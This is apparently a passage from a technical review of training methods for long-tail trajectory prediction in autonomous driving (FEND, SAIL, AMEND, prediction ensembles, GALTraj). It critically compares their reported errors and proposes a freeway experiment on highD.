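
| Training, pedestrian data | minFDE, baseline's worst 1% | minFDE, outside the worst 5% |
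|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 m | 0.26 m |
| Contrastive, by Kalman error | 2.33 m | 0.27 m |
| Clusters from the past only | 2.41 m | 0.27 m |
| Clusters from past and future | 2.23 m | 0.27 m |
| Full FEND | 2.13 m | 0.27 m |

Clustering worked considerably better when it used future trajectories. The table's first column favors every retrained network because its samples were chosen by the baseline's errors, but the gain does not seem to depend on this selection. On samples chosen by Kalman error, *AMEND* lists errors of 0.89 m for the baseline and 0.74 m for FEND, a 17% reduction, close to the 16% in the table.

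The nuScenes result is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues switched off the baseline's resampling when they added FEND. The error on the baseline's worst 1% fell from 3.09 m to 2.50 m, but they do not report the baseline without resampling, so some of the improvement may come from dropping a harmful step.

### SAIL's three definitions of the tail

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, extended contrastive training to samples that are dangerous or involve abrupt motion. They score each sample in three ways. The first score is the prediction error, measured as the minFDE of an already trained network, Trajectron++. Collision risk is the largest inverse time to collision with any other road user $j$ at any moment:

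$$y_r=\max_{t,j}\frac{\big[-(c_j-c)\cdot(v_j-v)\big]_+}{\lVert c_j-c\rVert^2}$$

where $c$ and $v$ are the target's position and velocity, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. State complexity combines the largest jerk with the largest rate of turning:

$$y_s=\alpha\max_t\lVert \text{jerk}(t)\rVert+\beta\max_t\lvert\text{yaw rate}(t)\rvert$$

The scores select very different samples. Rao and colleagues measured the overlap between two subsets as the number of samples in both divided by the number in either. The top 5% by error and the top 5% by collision risk overlapped by 1.4%. Two unrelated subsets of that size would overlap by about 2.6%, so the hardest samples were dangerous less often than expected by chance. Slow, dense traffic may be the reason, since vehicles there are close together but do not move far in a few seconds.

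Two of the definitions would need changes on a freeway. One is the collision-risk formula, which ignores lanes. When a car passes a truck that is 3.5 m to the side and 11 m/s slower, the formula peaks at 11/(2 × 3.5) = 1.6 per second, equivalent to a time to collision of 0.6 s. A car 50 m from a queue that is 20 m/s slower scores only 0.4 per second. Ordinary overtaking, which is very common in highD, would fill the list of dangerous samples.

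State complexity depends on jerk, which is calculated by differencing positions three times. At ten frames per second, a random position error of 10 cm becomes a jerk error of about 450 m/s³. Ranking unsmoothed NGSIM tracks by the maximum over eight seconds would therefore mostly sort them by noise.

### What SAIL's scores do during training

In SAIL, a small network uses a sample's three scores to choose one of four ways to alter its observed track: simplifying the path, shifting it, deleting some points, or keeping only one stretch. The contrastive loss treats the original and altered versions as positives. Every five epochs, SAIL sorts all feature vectors into five new clusters and pulls the members of each cluster together, pulling harder on those still far apart.

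SAIL also has to estimate the three scores from the observed motion and the map. All three depend partly on the future, so the encoder has to learn early signs that a situation will become difficult or dangerous. In tests that removed one component at a time, removing this one had the largest effect. The minFDE on the hardest 1% rose from 1.58 m to 2.10 m, and the error outside the worst 5% rose from 0.19 m to 0.24 m.

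The study's main result is a 28.8% lower minFDE than the next-best method on the hardest 1% of nuScenes, but that comparison seems to mix forecasts of different lengths. SAIL's figures are for two seconds, while the rows for FEND and for contrastive training repeat Wang and colleagues' figures for four seconds (eight half-second steps). SAIL's average minFDE is 0.23 m at two seconds but 0.48 m at four, compared with 0.26 m for FEND. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap, but the table does not show that SAIL is more accurate than FEND.

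For the other two kinds of tail, Rao and colleagues compared SAIL with an earlier predictor, Q-EANet, at equal forecast lengths. The table gives the minFDE after six seconds.

| Subset of nuScenes | Q-EANet | SAIL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk, top 1% | 1.65 m | 1.50 m | −9% |
| Collision risk, top 5% | 1.45 m | 1.40 m | −3% |
| Collision risk, the rest | 0.86 m | 0.79 m | −8% |
| Abrupt acceleration | 1.14 m | 1.01 m | −11% |
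| Abrupt deceleration | 1.15 m | 1.08 m | −6% |
| Abrupt lane changes | 1.64 m | 1.41 m | −14% |
| Sharp turns | 1.37 m | 1.28 m | −7% |
| Normal motion | 0.89 m | 0.78 m | −12% |

SAIL outperforms Q-EANet throughout, but its lead is about as large on ordinary samples as on most of the special ones, so it looks like a better predictor in general, with a particular strength in lane changes. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the design. The collision-risk figures are slightly inconsistent if "the rest" means the other 95%, because SAIL's overall mean should then be 0.82 m, not the reported 0.88 m.

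The most convincing evidence for SAIL is a comparison of predictors on their own worst 1% of samples, with five forecasts per sample. SAIL and another predictor, LAformer, have the same overall minFDE of 2.42 m, but SAIL averages 17.2 m on its worst 1%, which is still a very large error, while LAformer averages 19.0 m.

### Sub-networks that specialize

*AMEND* describes a system that divides the work of covering every kind of traffic among three copies of a network, called experts. It sorts the training samples into three clusters by their feature vectors and assigns one cluster to each expert. Each expert trains on all the data, with a weight of $1+\alpha$ on samples in its own cluster and $1-\alpha$ on the others. Another network, the router, then chooses which expert forecasts each new sample.

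On the pedestrian data, the minFDE for the top 1% of cases by Kalman error fell from 0.89 m to 0.75 m, and the 97% value-at-risk fell from 1.18 m to 1.11 m. The overall mean barely changed. The minADE fell only from 0.45 m to 0.43 m on the top 1% and did not change on the top 5%.

Specialization probably does not explain these gains. The router picked the best expert for only 37% to 39% of the samples, while a random choice among three would be right 33% of the time. Choosing an expert at random and measuring the error would show how much the router contributes.

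Routing has a more basic limit on freeways. The router chooses an expert using only the three observed seconds. Even if one expert predicts hard braking very well, the router has no basis for choosing it when the driver has not yet begun to brake and the traffic ahead gives no warning.

### Averaging several trained predictors

Thuremella and colleagues did no new training. They averaged the most likely forecasts from MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, weighting each by the confidence its network assigned to it. Each system's tail is its own worst 1%, so the comparison with MTR, the best single predictor by final displacement error (FDE), is fair. The table gives the FDE.

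| | MTR | Average of three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, worst 1% | 35.3 m | 30.3 m | −14% |
| nuScenes, all | 6.59 m | 5.91 m | −10% |
| Argoverse 2, worst 1% | 34.7 m | 30.9 m | −11% |
| Argoverse 2, all | 4.75 m | 4.69 m | −1% |

Some of the improvement in the tail comes simply from averaging the possible outcomes. If a driver is equally likely to stay in lane or move one lane over, a predictor that always picks one lane is wrong by 3.5 m half of the time. A forecast halfway between the lanes is wrong by 1.75 m every time. The mean error is the same and the worst errors are half as large, but the forecast follows the lane marking, where no driver intends to travel. Thuremella and colleagues describe failures in which the average falls between two real options, and suggest using disagreement among the networks as a warning.

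Their confidence value for the averaged forecast is

$$c=\frac{1}{1+\det(\Sigma)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the three predicted positions, which describes how far they spread in each direction. For a straight freeway this is a poor choice. If the networks place a car 110, 130 and 150 m ahead at exactly the same position across the lane, the determinant is zero and the confidence is a perfect 1, although the forecasts are up to 40 m apart. Adding up the variances in the two directions, instead of taking the determinant, would avoid this.

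Running all three networks took 101 ms per scene, compared with 64 ms for MTR alone.

### Generating new versions of failed scenes

GALTraj is meant to avoid the memorization that comes from repeating the same tracks. It uses a diffusion model to generate variants of the scenes on which the network currently fails. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic trajectories by removing a little noise at a time.

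To control how far a variant departs from the recording, GALTraj adds a limited amount of noise to the recorded future and then has the model remove it. Park and colleagues use different amounts for different road users:

- Vehicles whose motion the network failed to predict get noise from only 25% of the steps, so they still move much as recorded.
- Road users that interact strongly with them get 60%.
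- Everyone else starts from pure noise and receives a new future, with corrections that discourage collisions and driving off the road.

The generated variants change only the future, so the network would keep training on the same histories. GALTraj therefore shifts the time window by a random amount, which turns part of the generated future into observed past. It also samples the newest variants more often than older data, but always keeps ordinary scenes in the training data.

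Only some of the reported gains were measured on scenes outside the training data. The largest, a 69% reduction in error on the hardest 1% of Waymo (from 7.38 m to 2.29 m), was measured on the training scenes. Park and colleagues present it as a test of whether the network has the capacity to fit hard samples. The 7.38 m starting point is odd, because ordinary QCNet has an error of only 4.81 m on the hardest 1% of the new scenes in the main comparison, and networks usually do worse on new scenes. One possible explanation is that the 7.38 m belongs to a network that had completed only two-thirds of its training, the point at which GALTraj starts to generate scenes. Some of the drop would then come from completing the training.

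Park and colleagues do not name the test scenes in their main comparison, but they present it as their evidence of performance outside the training scenes, and their stated goal is accuracy on validation data. Each network received the same number of samples per epoch. Value-at-risk here is the 99.9% quantile of minADE.

| Training of QCNet | Waymo, value-at-risk | Waymo, mean minFDE | Argoverse 2, value-at-risk | Argoverse 2, mean minFDE |
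|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.42 m | 0.654 m | 7.22 m | 0.545 m |
| Resampling | 8.01 m | 0.668 m | 6.86 m | 0.571 m |
| Contrastive | 6.71 m | 0.613 m | 5.97 m | 0.544 m |
| Unguided generation | 7.91 m | 0.612 m | 6.95 m | 0.530 m |
| GALTraj | 6.05 m | 0.558 m | 5.66 m | 0.524 m |

GALTraj has the best results in every column. With MTR instead of QCNet, its value-at-risk on Waymo was 25% lower than with ordinary training. Contrastive training achieves most of the same improvement on the tail without a diffusion model. Keeping the failed vehicle close to its recorded motion was essential to GALTraj, since the value-at-risk on Waymo was 7.56 m without that step.

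The same step would preserve a tracking fault. If a swapped label makes a car appear to jump into the next lane, the network will fail on that scene, and GALTraj will generate more cars that jump. It can also distort probabilities, as outcome-based weights do, because it adds examples of the future the network failed to predict but not of the more common futures that could have followed the same history.

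### Choosing training data for a planner

*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared three kinds of score for selecting training data. The data was for a planner, which decides how the automated car itself should drive, not for a trajectory predictor. The planner learned from over 100,000 recorded Waymo scenarios by offline reinforcement learning, which uses logged driving without trying out actions on the road.

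The heuristic score adds up signs of difficulty, such as jerk, converging paths, closeness to the road edge and the number of road users. The rarity score is high when the recorded driver's combination of acceleration and turning is uncommon in the data. For the uncertainty score, Guillen-Perez trained five simple driving networks on different 80% portions of the data and measured how much the actions varied between networks. Each score had two versions, one for single moments and one for whole scenarios.

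All six versions beat uniform sampling in simulation. Weighting by uncertainty worked best, cutting the collision rate from 16.0% to 5.5%. Over 1,000 test scenarios, that is about 160 collisions versus 55, far too large a difference to come from the choice of scenarios. The ranking of the six scores is less certain, because Guillen-Perez trained only one planner for each. Weighting single moments worked better for quick reactions, and weighting whole scenarios for planning further ahead.

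Disagreement between networks is a sensible score for a predictor too, because it identifies samples where more data should help. But a predictor may not gain as much as a planner. A planner trained on too much emergency braking may become overcautious, which can still lower its collision rate, whereas the same bias makes a predictor forecast braking that does not happen.

### Do ordinary samples pay for the gains?

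Training that targets hard cases sometimes makes a predictor less accurate on other cases. The clearest example is reweighting, which raised the average error by 75% or more on every dataset in experiments by Makansi and colleagues. Milder methods do less harm. When Wang and colleagues added FEND to another predictor, Y-Net, on a set of drone recordings, the minFDE on the hardest 1% fell by 19%, but the error outside the worst 5% rose by 3%. They acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy on easy samples.

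An overall mean can hide a loss on easier samples because it also includes the hard ones. On Argoverse 2, averaging three predictors gave almost the same overall error as MTR. But the mean error over each model's worst 10% of samples fell from 18.0 m with MTR to 16.7 m with the average, so the mean over the other 90% must have risen, from about 3.28 m to 3.36 m. On nuScenes, the same calculation gives a 9% lower error outside the worst 10%, so averaging does not always increase error on the easier samples.

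GALTraj seems to have improved predictions for ordinary samples on Waymo. Mean minFDE there fell by 0.096 m. If only the hardest 1% had improved, their minFDE would have had to fall by 9.6 m, but their minADE fell by only 1.4 m. On Argoverse 2, mean minFDE fell by 0.021 m, and improvements on the hardest samples could account for most of that.

None of these comparisons tests whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, for example whether lane changes forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time. In ordinary traffic, these probabilities are the part of the forecast most likely to get worse when a method gives unexpected futures more weight.

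### The missing freeway experiment

The main studies of training on hard cases (FEND, SAIL, *AMEND*, GALTraj and the methods they build on) have no reported results for NGSIM, highD or exiD, though other experiments on freeway recordings may exist. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* comes fairly close, since it selected highD windows in which the leading car's speed varied, but this selection does not by itself show whether it improved the predictor.

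The gains could be smaller on freeways. Many hard samples in cities involve turns that a network could learn to anticipate from a map. When a freeway driver brakes or changes lanes without warning, the input may contain no such clue, and giving the case more weight in training does not add one.

highD is large enough for a direct test. A team could train on four of its six locations and test on the other two, comparing ordinary training with resampling by Kalman error, resampling by rarity of the history, and contrastive training based on clusters of similar motion. It should repeat each run from several random starting points, because ordinary retraining alone can lower the error on a fixed list of earlier failures. The results should include each network's own largest errors along and across the road, as well as a check of its lane-change probabilities. Without that check, a predictor that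 expects a lane change from nearly every driver could look like an improvement.
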